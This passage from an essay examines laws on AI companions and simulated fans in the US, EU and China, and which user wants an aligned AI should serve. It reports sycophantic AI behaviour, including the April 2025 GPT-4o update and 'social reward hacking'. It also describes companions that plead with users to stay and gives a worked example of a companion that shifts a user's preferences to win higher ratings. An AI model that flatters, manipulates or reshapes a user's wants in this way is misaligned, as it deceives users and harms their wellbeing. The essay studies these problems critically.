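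NGL and two of its founders agreed to pay $5 million, most of it for refunds, and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18. The settlement also bars them from misrepresenting who sent a message on any app. In January 2026 the FTC announced how customers could claim refunds.

A complaint against Sendit, a similar app, followed in September 2025. The FTC alleges that Sendit's operator, Iconic Hearts, sent users fake messages such as "would you ever get with me?" and then sold them a membership that promised to reveal the sender. The complaint also alleges that in 2022 more than 116,000 users reported being under 13, and that the chief executive knew of complaints about fake messages. The case was still pending in November 2025.

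Both apps allegedly sold users the hope that somebody was interested in them. Neither is accused of inventing praise, but the same reasoning would apply. If an app for amateur singers mixed computer-generated compliments with human ones and charged a singer to see who had sent them, it would be deceiving her in the same way.

Companies seem to face less legal risk when someone else creates the fake admirer. In 2019 the FTC sued Match Group, which owns several dating sites. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC alleged that Match tried to sell subscriptions by sending people alerts about "likes" and "favorites" that purported to come from real users. Many of the alerts allegedly came from accounts that Match had flagged as likely scammers. A federal judge dismissed this part of the case in 2022 under a law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Bloomberg Law's *Match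 Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025) reported that Match settled the remaining claims for $14 million without admitting liability. The settlement terms cover guarantees, billing disputes and cancellation, not fake interest.

### Telling users that a companion isn't human

Other laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) explains that this includes being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. But the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, requires a general notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Grok's animated companion Ani might therefore not have to show adults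 this notice.

Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that individuals can sue for at least $1,000, so even a small operator has some reason to comply.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, whether or not anyone would be fooled. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and again after every three hours of continuous use. The law defines AI companions more narrowly than California's does, covering systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a conversation about personal matters.

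In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has imposed a similar duty since 2 August 2026. Providers must design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty applies whether or not the system acts as a companion.

In a simulated crowd, an AI fan that remembers the singer's open-mic night and asks how she felt about it probably fits both American definitions. A fan that posts a row of hearts and never returns probably fits neither, but the European rule would still apply.

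The three laws do little for bystanders because they require notices only for users. These notices may also protect users less than lawmakers hope, since an AI label did little to weaken the effect of flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

### China's rules on dependence

China's Interim Measures on humanlike AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, directly address dependence. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't provide such interaction.

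The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a Japanese translation of the full text of the interim measures. Article 8 bans pandering to users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships are damaged. It also bans manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Article 10 bans providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or inducing addiction.

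The ban on pandering is close to a ban on sycophancy, but it seems to apply only when flattery, dependence and damaged relationships occur together. An app that lavishly praised the singer's songs wouldn't violate the ban if she still went to the open-mic night every Thursday. If she stopped going, regulators would still have to show that the app was the reason, and researchers have found such a link hard to establish even in studies with hundreds of participants.

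Other articles regulate the design of companions and are easier to enforce. Users must have a simple way to leave, and a companion may not keep talking to stop them. This should rule out pleas like those De Freitas found on major companion platforms. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind them to watch the time.

China's two-hour reminder applies to all users in City-Yuwa's translation, but Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes it as a measure for users who show signs of dependence. Either way, most players of a game like Status might never see the reminder, because their average daily use is under two hours and the rule counts only unbroken use.

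Fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation harms people's lives or health. But regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a much bigger threat to a large platform. Latham & Watkins think the Measures probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

### What the platforms removed

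The Measures don't ban companions for adults, and Article 6 encourages companies to develop them for elderly people, but three of China's largest technology companies withdrew theirs. Tencent removed companions from its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June. According to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026), Alibaba said it would disable Qwen's humanlike agents on 10 July and its other agents by 15 July. ByteDance also chose 15 July for Doubao, whose users lost tutors and assistants with fixed personalities as well as romantic partners.

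The companies may have had other motives. Doubao described the closure as a product adjustment. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes the industry observer Liu Dingding, who thought the platforms wanted both to comply with the rules and to spend less on features that earned little.

Many users were distraught. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Some users uninstalled the apps in protest or tried to revive their partners by uploading old chats elsewhere, and others urged people to phone the authorities. Many suspected that the government wanted women to have more children, though the Measures mention no such aim.

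Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a user who seems to be the kind of person the rules should help. A woman surnamed Chen modelled a Doubao agent on her ex-boyfriend, uploaded recordings of his voice and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She became addicted, and the agent made her cling harder to the past. But when Doubao closed the feature, she moved her data to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, and paid for a new version of him on a third platform. Neither felt the same, and she said she would gladly pay to have the original back.

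Other companion apps reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began to require identity checks, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). So at least some users changed apps instead of giving up AI companions. But journalists are more likely to hear from people who are upset, so these interviews can't show how many others returned to their friends.

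The closures also caused harm that the Measures hardly address. Article 20 requires providers to announce when a service will end, but not to help users keep what they had. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, argues that platforms should let people save their memories, move their characters elsewhere and mourn. Doubao allowed exports and gave users three months to move their characters to Maoxiang. But the two apps run on separate servers, and users doubted that the characters would be the same.

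### Minors and sexual content

Lawmakers restrict companions much more tightly for minors than for adults. China bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18 and requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 can use any other humanlike companion. Providers must also offer a mode for minors that lets parents block particular characters and limit spending. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI.

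California's SB 243 is milder. It requires operators to tell users they know are minors that the chatbot is AI and, by default, to suggest a break at least every three hours. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) adds that operators must take steps to limit sexually explicit content for these users. An early version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis from July 2025, would also have required operators to take steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging users to use them more. Legislators dropped that provision, which would have affected fame games more than any they kept.

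California added to these rules in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The new laws also penalise technology companies for harm to children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). A game like Status is hard to classify under such laws because it looks like a social network but consists of AI characters. The classification matters because many of its players are teenagers.

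Character.AI had already adopted a stricter rule. In November 2025, after several families sued over harm to their children, the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters and offered them interactive stories instead. It evidently considers fiction with a plot safer for teenagers than an unstructured relationship. The stories are closer to Status than to a devoted partner.

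China's Measures ban obscene material for users of any age, making sexual content the one area where China's rules restrict adults more than protections for minors do elsewhere. Companions often produce sexual content. When the Chinese developer MiniMax withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores in 2023, the product manager said 80% of users would have suggestive or explicit conversations with their companions.

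### What AI companies ask of their models

AI companies also publish rules for their own models. They are free to change these rules, and a model may not follow them, but they affect any app that uses the model to simulate fame.

OpenAI and Anthropic both discourage flattery. In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to give constructive feedback instead of empty praise. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to be sycophantic or to encourage people to use it more than is good for them.

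OpenAI and Anthropic approach reliance slightly differently. OpenAI wants its models to support users' ties to other people, even when a user is looking for companionship, and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it but also show concern for whether the person has other support. Whether reflection is the right test depends on which of a person's wants should count.

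OpenAI is more specific about romance, prohibiting romantic roleplay with users under 18 and erotica for users of any age, though it allows erotica in contexts such as creative writing. Anthropic relies more on general principles. A business can give Claude a new name and personality, but can't use it to manipulate customers against their own interests or have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

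Anthropic's honesty rules for Claude apply to sincere statements, not to lines spoken in a role. If a singer pretends to be a pop star in a game, Claude could therefore play her fan, but if she stepped out of the game and asked about her own song, it should answer honestly. In apps such as SocialAI and Parallel Live, where simulated fans praise the user rather than a character, it would be much harder to tell when the role ends.

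Character.AI's safety measures for adults focus on disclosure and explicit content. Each chat includes a reminder that the character isn't a real person and that users should treat what it says as fiction. The company also notifies users after an hour and bans pornography, but none of these rules would prevent a character from adoring the user.

### The rules applied to the singer's app

Suppose the singer is an adult and her app states plainly that all her fans are artificial. The table shows how the main laws would probably apply.

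| Law | Allowed? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer protection law | Yes | No message or advertisement may suggest that the fans are people |
| California's SB 243 | Yes | Fans who can sustain a relationship trigger the duty to have a suicide-prevention procedure |
| New York's companion law | Yes | Fans who remember her and ask about her feelings trigger regular notices |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | She must know that the fans are AI |
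| China's Interim Measures | Probably | The app must not aim to replace her social life, or pander to her until she is dependent and her relationships suffer |

California exempts chatbots in video games, but only if they can discuss only the game. A fame game whose fans respond to whatever the player posts would probably not qualify. In China, the app would also have to pass a safety assessment before launch if its fans provided continuing emotional interaction. A company that advertised it as a substitute for real social media would be taking a risk under Article 10.

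None of the laws in the table mentions fame, rank or admiration. The closest American rule is the FTC's rule on fake reviews and testimonials, which took effect in October 2024. It bans selling or buying fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers or views generated by bots, when they can be used to misrepresent someone's importance for a commercial purpose. Buyers break it only if they knew or should have known that the indicators were fake.

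The singer could break that rule if she bought a million fake followers on a real platform and used them to get a paid booking, but she wouldn't break it by enjoying a million simulated fans in a private app. The men in Parallel Live's promotional videos probably wouldn't break it either, because they use their fake audiences to impress women, which isn't a commercial purpose.

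## Which of a user's wants should an aligned AI system serve?

An AI system that gives people what they want has to put some of their wants ahead of others. An amateur singer may want to hear that her new song is brilliant, but also want to know whether it really is and wish she cared less about applause. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values, often use preferences as a proxy for values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most never defined values and relied heavily on preferences.

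This question is hard to answer for status because one person's wish for it can conflict with everyone else's, and because an AI companion can change that wish while serving it.

### Goetz's problem

In 2010 the writer Phil Goetz imagined two powerful AIs, each built to give everyone what they value. One serves people who value things for what they are, as a collector may love old cars, and its job is hard but it might succeed. The other serves people who want to rank above everyone else. Goetz called its job impossible, since it can hardly raise one person without lowering another.

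He took his examples from Hollywood memoirs, which are a poor guide to ordinary people. But the problem arises even if only some people care about rank for its own sake, and nearly half the respondents in the Harvard survey described earlier gave up income to stay ahead of others.

Some of Goetz's readers answered that an AI could still improve everyone's life. They said even people who always lost status contests might much prefer to lose them in a better world. One reader thought a middle-class person today probably lives far better than a king did in 4000 BC. Another made what they called a wild guess that 75% of people would still say they would rather have been the king.

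A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi helps to show what such an AI would do. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that it rests on a few assumptions. The AI and all the humans choose consistently, in the sense that expected utility theory defines, and the humans share the same beliefs. The AI also prefers any outcome that everybody prefers. It must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, the numbers that represent how strongly they prefer each outcome:

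U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Suppose an AI adds up the wishes of ten singers, weighting them equally, and all ten care equally about each step up the ranking. Rank then adds the same amount to the sum whoever comes first, so the AI would ignore rank and improve everything else, as Goetz's readers hoped. But if one singer craves first place twice as much as the others do, the sum is largest when she gets it. In general, the AI would give the top places to whoever craved them most.

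Other readers wanted to persuade people to value things they can share. Goetz objected to an AI doing this, because the AI was meant to preserve human goals and would defeat that purpose by correcting those goals first. One reader agreed that an AI shouldn't do it but saw nothing wrong with people persuading one another, and said they did so all the time.

The remaining suggestion was to supply the illusion of rank. One reader proposed giving every human two dozen artificial minions, which would put all humans in the top 5% of humanlike beings. Goetz had already argued that this wouldn't work, because if part of what a person values is that someone else ranks lower, giving everyone the feeling of winning replaces that value instead of satisfying it.

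He seems right about that. But people are sometimes glad of a substitute, and his argument doesn't show that this one is worthless.

### Five standards

Suppose the singer plays her AI companion a new, rather weak song on a Thursday evening. She would love to hear that it is brilliant, although she asked for honest opinions when she set the companion up. She hasn't noticed that the regulars at the open-mic night have been drifting away from her since she started missing Thursdays. She would like to be someone who turns up for her friends. She would also enjoy watching a simulated crowd boo her rival, who always gets the last slot.

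An AI could aim for present satisfaction and do whatever pleases the user now. It would call the song brilliant, keep the fans cheering until the open-mic night was over, and boo the rival. This standard is the easiest to apply because ratings and continued use measure it fairly directly.

It could instead follow her stated wishes, which include her request for honesty. She can check whether it has done what she asked and correct it if it hasn't. But what people ask for depends on how the question is worded. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often construct preferences on the spot. For example, they view a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. The singer would probably say yes more often to an app that offered "supportive fans" than to one that offered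 "fans who praise anything".

Informed wishes are what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Harsanyi called these a person's true preferences. If she knew that the regulars were drifting away, she would probably want to go out and see them. But she never expresses these wishes, so somebody has to guess them, and a company could easily convince itself that any well-informed user would want to pay for its premium plan.

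The singer's endorsed wishes are the ones she wants to have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants to be free of that desire. Kanwal and Tran similarly sort preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. The singer's longing for praise is a short-term want, whereas she sees turning up for her friends as part of who she is. Current training methods mostly miss this difference. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises alignment that treats all human feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

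But people can disown a harmless want out of shame. A lonely man may wish he didn't enjoy his AI girlfriend only because his brother would laugh at him, and it isn't obvious that an AI should act on that wish.

Laundered preferences are those left after removing wishes that don't deserve weight, such as spiteful ones. The philosopher Robert Goodin discussed this filtering in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). Laundering would rule out booing the rival but gives little guidance on the song, so an AI would have to combine it with another standard.

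| Standard | Call the weak song brilliant? | Keep the fans cheering through the open-mic night? | Boo the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present satisfaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stated wishes | No, because she asked for honesty | Yes, unless she asked for a reminder | Yes, if she asks |
| Informed wishes | No | Probably not | Possibly |
| Endorsed wishes | Probably not | No | Only if she is comfortable with wanting it |
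| Laundered preferences | Depends on her other wishes | Depends on her other wishes | No |

The standards conflict much less when nothing is at stake. If she pretends to be a pop star for half an hour, all five would probably permit the app to supply a cheering crowd.

### When approval is the target

An AI system that serves users' present satisfaction can end up flattering them. This happened after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted absurd examples. The model reportedly described a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

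The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change of this kind can make a model flatter users without the developer intending it. In an invented example, the main reward scores an honest reply half a point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply a full point higher. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.4, the honest reply scores 0.1 higher overall. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher, and training will push the model towards flattery.

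A few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, so it released the update. It later said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

The episode doesn't show that users wanted honesty all along. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many people asked for the old model back that the company restored it for paying customers within days. GPT-4o no longer had the April update by then, and people missed the model for many reasons. But an AI that simply followed stated wishes would have had to count their requests too.

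Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, call the broader danger "social reward hacking". In AI safety, "reward hacking" means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it can clean up more mess. In the social version, an AI uses social cues, such as flattery or affection, to win high ratings or longer conversations at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Kirk and colleagues think this may be most worrying when nobody intends it, because people at least know to guard against deliberate manipulators such as scammers.

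*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) blames sycophancy on training models to produce what people like, and recommends training them to avoid what people reject. It argues that the list of things to avoid is finite, while what people like has no natural limit. This approach might prevent offences users notice, such as a fan insulting the singer's grandmother, but it would do less about flattery, which users often fail to notice.

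### Should a wish to outrank others count?

Harsanyi wanted to add up people's preferences but exclude antisocial ones, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarians care about satisfying people's wishes out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't require helping them to hurt another. He thought the moral community should exclude only the hostile part of someone's personality, not the whole person.

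This rules out the singer's wish to see her rival booed, but probably not her wish for a million listeners. She may bear no ill will towards the singers those listeners would otherwise have heard, just as a runner can want to win a race without wanting anyone to trip.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what a person gets themselves, from external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim support the pool because they admire swimmers. If the town counts their wishes, the swimmers' interests in effect count twice. Counting the wishes of people who oppose the pool because they despise swimmers would make the swimmers' interests count for less. Dworkin thought a government that did either would fail to treat everyone as an equal.

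A user's wish to rank first is partly external in Dworkin's sense, because it concerns what others get as well as what the user gets. But Dworkin excluded external preferences from the reasons governments can use to justify their decisions. An app that simulates a crowd for one user doesn't decide what anybody else receives, so his reason for excluding the wish hardly applies to the app.

Economists have asked how much the exclusion matters in practice. In *Paternalism against Veblen* (2018), Thomas Aronsson and Olof Johansson-Stenman compared the best income taxes for two imaginary governments. One respects people's wish to consume more than others, and the other, a paternalist one, gives that wish no weight. The two governments often have very similar tax rules, and sometimes identical ones.

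Suppose, for example, that an extra singing lesson is worth 10 to each of many similar singers, 6 for singing better and 4 for getting ahead of the others. If they all take the lesson, nobody gets ahead. The government that respects the wish to get ahead counts 10 for each singer but subtracts the 4 she loses when the others improve, which leaves 6. The paternalist government never counts the 4, so it also gets 6. Both conclude that singers will take too many lessons, because each singer values a lesson at 10 rather than 6.

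The two approaches give different results when status is simulated. If an app gives the singer the same 4 points of pleasure from getting ahead of artificial rivals, no real person falls behind. Someone who respects her wish therefore counts the full 4, while someone who excludes it still counts nothing. The choice between the approaches made little difference to the tax system, but it makes a large difference to the case for simulated status.

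Whether the AI should grant the wish depends on the reason for excluding it. If rank deserves no weight because one person's gain is another's loss, the objection no longer applies when the losers are artificial. If hostility deserves no help even when it hurts nobody, as Harsanyi's argument suggests, the AI should still decline to boo the rival. It could cheer the singer, though, since enjoying applause isn't hostile.

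Even an AI that only added up preferences would have to filter them somewhat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to people's preferences about their own welfare, which leave out their concern for how others fare. What people tell a developer they like may also differ from what they think developers should offer. For example, they might say they would personally enjoy a model that wrote copyrighted stories, but still think on reflection that developers shouldn't offer one.

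### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing, in response to what they can and can't have. He distinguished these from preferences that people change deliberately. The singer is like the fox if she sneers at famous people because she will never be one, but if she sets out to enjoy singing for eight people and succeeds, she has reshaped her own wants, as the Stoics advised.

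Adaptive preferences are a problem for any AI that serves people's current wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people's preferences adjust to the options available to them. Someone who has very little may therefore not ask for more. A man who stopped hoping for a partner after years of rejection might sincerely say he wants only an AI girlfriend, and an AI that acted on that statement would be satisfying a wish that disappointment had produced.

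But adaptation can also be sensible. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as rational, and uses the person's own appraisal to tell good ones from bad. A man of fifty who no longer wants to be a child star has lost nothing by changing his mind. When status really is out of reach, ceasing to want it may be the best outcome, and simulation could make that harder. A singer who performs for a million simulated fans a night might hold on to a wish for fame that she would otherwise have outgrown by forty.

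The app could also produce its own sour grapes. After a month of adoration, she might decide that the regulars have no taste and that their polite clapping was never worth having, and so stop wanting applause she could actually get.

### Systems that change what people want

An AI companion can benefit from changes in its user's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a mathematical model of an AI whose actions affect what its user prefers. If developers wrongly assume that preferences stay fixed, they may reward the AI for changing them in ways users don't really want.

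Suppose the singer rates an honest companion 6 out of 10 every day. Another companion spends its first 30 days disparaging the open-mic night, which annoys her, so she rates it 5. After that, she has lost interest in the open-mic night, wants only her fans' praise, and rates the companion 9. Its total rating matches the honest companion's after 40 days and reaches 3,165 after a year, compared with 2,190. Yet if someone had described those later evenings to her at the start, she might have rated them 2.

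The totals depend on which version of the singer gives the scores and how far ahead the system is trained to optimise. A system trained only to raise tomorrow's score would have no reason to start on the open-mic night, because scores would fall at first. The 2024 paper finds that the choice of how far ahead an AI optimises may help limit unwanted influence, but only partly.

It also compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and finds that each either tends to permit unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious. For example, a companion that could never affect the singer's wants couldn't suggest that she try harmony singing, because she might come to love it.

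*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that the usual methods train a model on a snapshot of preferences, which goes out of date when the user changes. But if developers keep updating the snapshot with the singer's latest ratings, they reward the companion for any change it has made to her tastes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a related incentive. Suppose a system tries to maximise its points, and earns 9 an hour for playing her fans and 5 for criticising her lyrics. It could then raise its total by steering her towards the game. They suggest designing systems that compare outcomes within an activity but have no preference between activities. Such a system would play her fans as well as it could while she wanted that, but would do nothing to keep her in the game. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this reliably at scale.

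### Who decides?

The argument for supplying simulated status appeals to the user's autonomy. An adult singer who knows that her fans are artificial is choosing how to spend her own evenings. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good isn't a sufficient reason. People may spend every weekend reading romances, and most of us would resent a librarian who limited how many they could borrow.

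A developer that refuses to give the singer simulated fans because real respect would be better for her is acting paternalistically, since it replaces her judgement of her own good with its own. Its judgement may also be wrong, because philosophers disagree about whether simulated admiration makes a life worse, and the developer knows little about what she would otherwise do with her evening. The most isolated people would also lose the most from such a refusal.

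One company's refusal doesn't take away much freedom, though, because users can go elsewhere, just as people can hire another portrait painter if the first won't flatter them. The objection is stronger against a law, or against a refusal by a few AI companies whose models run most of the apps.

Mill also allowed an official to pull a man back from an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he understands the danger, he may cross. A companion could likewise tell the singer what seems to be happening on Thursdays and leave the decision to her. But someone who knows about a rotten plank can step over it, while flattery seems to sway people even when they know where it comes from. Mill also excluded children from his principle, and many players of the fame game Status are teenagers.

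The autonomy argument covers the singer's choice to have fans, but she didn't choose a companion that begs her to stay, or one that a developer has tuned on other users' ratings until she finds it hard to stop using. A developer can leave those features out without overriding any decision of hers.

Sometimes her decisions conflict. Suppose she tells the app to close at seven on Thursdays, then at seven tells it to stay open. Whatever the app does, it will override one of her instructions. It might make her wait ten minutes before reopening, which leaves her free to change her mind but makes it a little less likely that she will. Kirk and colleagues mention this kind of designed friction as a way to keep people's abilities from weakening when an AI does too much for them.

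They describe autonomy as making choices that are authentically one's own and not the result of someone else's agency, and concede that it is hard to tell legitimate changes in preference from undue influence. The philosopher Benjamin Lang proposes personal AI advisers that help people pursue their own aspirations. A critic fears that such advisers could manipulate people who have less power than the advisers' owners. Lang (2025) replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that his blueprint should rule out interference by third parties if developers honour it. A company may find that condition hard to meet if it earns money when the singer aspires to have more fans.

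### What could replace preferences?

Kirk and colleagues propose "socioaffective alignment", which means aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for how the AI and its user influence each other. A long relationship with a companion can change both what the singer wants and how she judges whether she is getting it.

They describe three conflicts within a single person: between present and future well-being, between accepting an AI's influence and making one's own choices, and between the value of AI companionship and the need for human company. They analyze these conflicts using a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and relatedness, the sense of connection to others. These needs are a steadier target for developers than the singer's nightly ratings. For instance, false praise makes her feel competent without improving her singing. But the theory doesn't specify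 how much human company she should give up for an evening's comfort.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people prefer things for reasons, and an AI that learns only the preferences misses those reasons. Even the people who rate replies during training mostly judge whether a reply is truthful or helpful, rather than whether they would enjoy it. Truthfulness and helpfulness are standards for doing a job well.

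An AI system should therefore meet the standards of its role. On this account, a good general assistant admits that it may not know what a person wants, and leaves hard choices to them. It understands that someone's values can matter more than their latest request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people. Such an assistant would tell the singer that her second verse drags, and might ask whether she was going out tonight or try to talk her out of booing her rival.

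The proposal works less well for a simulated fan, because it isn't clear what a good simulated fan does. A good actor playing a fan would gush over a weak song, which a good assistant wouldn't do. Someone has to decide which role the app has before that role's standards can determine how it should respond, and a companion that cheers, advises and flirts in the same conversation has several roles.

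Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate these standards. That would give the open-mic regulars a say in how the singer's companion treats Thursdays, which they wouldn't have if it served only her preferences. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations and not to their flaws, agrees that matching preferences is the wrong goal but warns that people with bad values might negotiate bad standards. For example, if everyone involved enjoyed flattery, they could approve a companion that flatters.

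The paper's remedy is a minimum set of objective requirements that nobody can bargain away, even though this rules out a vast range of preferences people really have. These requirements might well include a ban on telling the singer that her fans are human. But people who disagree about flattery will probably also disagree about whether the requirements should forbid it.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* discusses a milder compromise, "personalisation within bounds", which lets people adjust a model to their taste within their community's rules. The singer could choose gushing or dry fans, but not fans who urge her to cut off her friends.

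Kanwal and Tran think alignment should govern how people's preferences develop. They want those preferences to stay coherent, rest on accurate beliefs and remain ones the person endorses on reflection, with limits on manipulation. This addresses the singer's situation more directly than asking whether she enjoyed tonight. A developer could look at whether she still cares about her friends after a year and, if she doesn't, whether she accepts the reasons. But a company that monitored and managed her wants would have more power over her than one that only satisfied them.

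It also matters who checks the result. Smart and colleagues found that researchers increasingly use language models in place of people to train and evaluate other models, and worry that this will leave fewer ways to contest the values those models end up with. A model could approve the singer's companion as supportive without anyone consulting her or the regulars who miss her on Thursdays.
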